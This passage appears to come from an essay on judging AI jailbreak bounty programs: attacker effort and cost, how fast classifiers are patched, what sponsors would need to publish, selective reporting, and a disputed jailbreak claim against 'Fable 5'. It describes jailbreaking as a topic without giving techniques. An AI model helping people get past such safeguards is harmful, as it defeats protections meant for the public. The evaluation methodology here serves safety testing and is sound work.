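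Both figures are useful. An attacker who already knows whom to hire might need only 50 hours of work, or $10,000 at $200 an hour, while one who has to pay a crowd of strangers until somebody succeeds might need 3,700 hours, or $740,000. If a sponsor publishes only the winners' times, its model looks cheaper to break than it is for most people. Publishing only total hours overstates the cost for an expert.

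The effort needed to find a jailbreak differs from the effort needed to use it. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can skip the search. The draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners therefore scores the two separately.

A jailbreak's benefit to an attacker depends on how quickly the developer responds. A jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find requires ten hours of effort per day of use if it works for five days, but only one hour if it works for 50. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. It expected publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It could check this forecast by measuring and publishing the actual share of days.

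For an unclaimed prize to mean much, a sponsor would have to publish:

- the exact version of the model and its safeguards, any changes during the test, and how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests;
- the reward, the standard for winning it and who made the decision;
- how many people were eligible, how many took part, what experience and tools they had, and how many hours each spent, including those who gave up;
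- partial successes, rejected claims, and any successes by people outside the program.

Anthropic has published much of this, more than most developers have, so outsiders can criticize its conclusions in detail. The main gaps are the hours spent on three of the four later versions, the total payments for all four, and what the outside experts spent.

Rejected claims belong on the list because the sponsor usually decides what counts as a break. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that after a finder publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders have to take its word unless an independent referee can see the evidence.

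Before the test begins, a sponsor should also promise to publish the results. Suppose a company runs five programs, each with a 50% chance of ending without a winner. The chance that at least one ends that way is about 97%, and the company could advertise that one and not report the others. Rehse and colleagues warn that developers who choose both the incentives and what to report can cherry-pick in this way, and they call for standardized reports.

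The sponsor could also test the program by offering the same reward, under the same rules, for breaking an older version of the model that it knows has a universal jailbreak. Finders would not be told which version is which. If they break the old version in 30 hours but can't break the new one in 3,000, the unclaimed prize is good evidence that the new version is stronger. If they break neither, the program is too weak to show anything about the new version.
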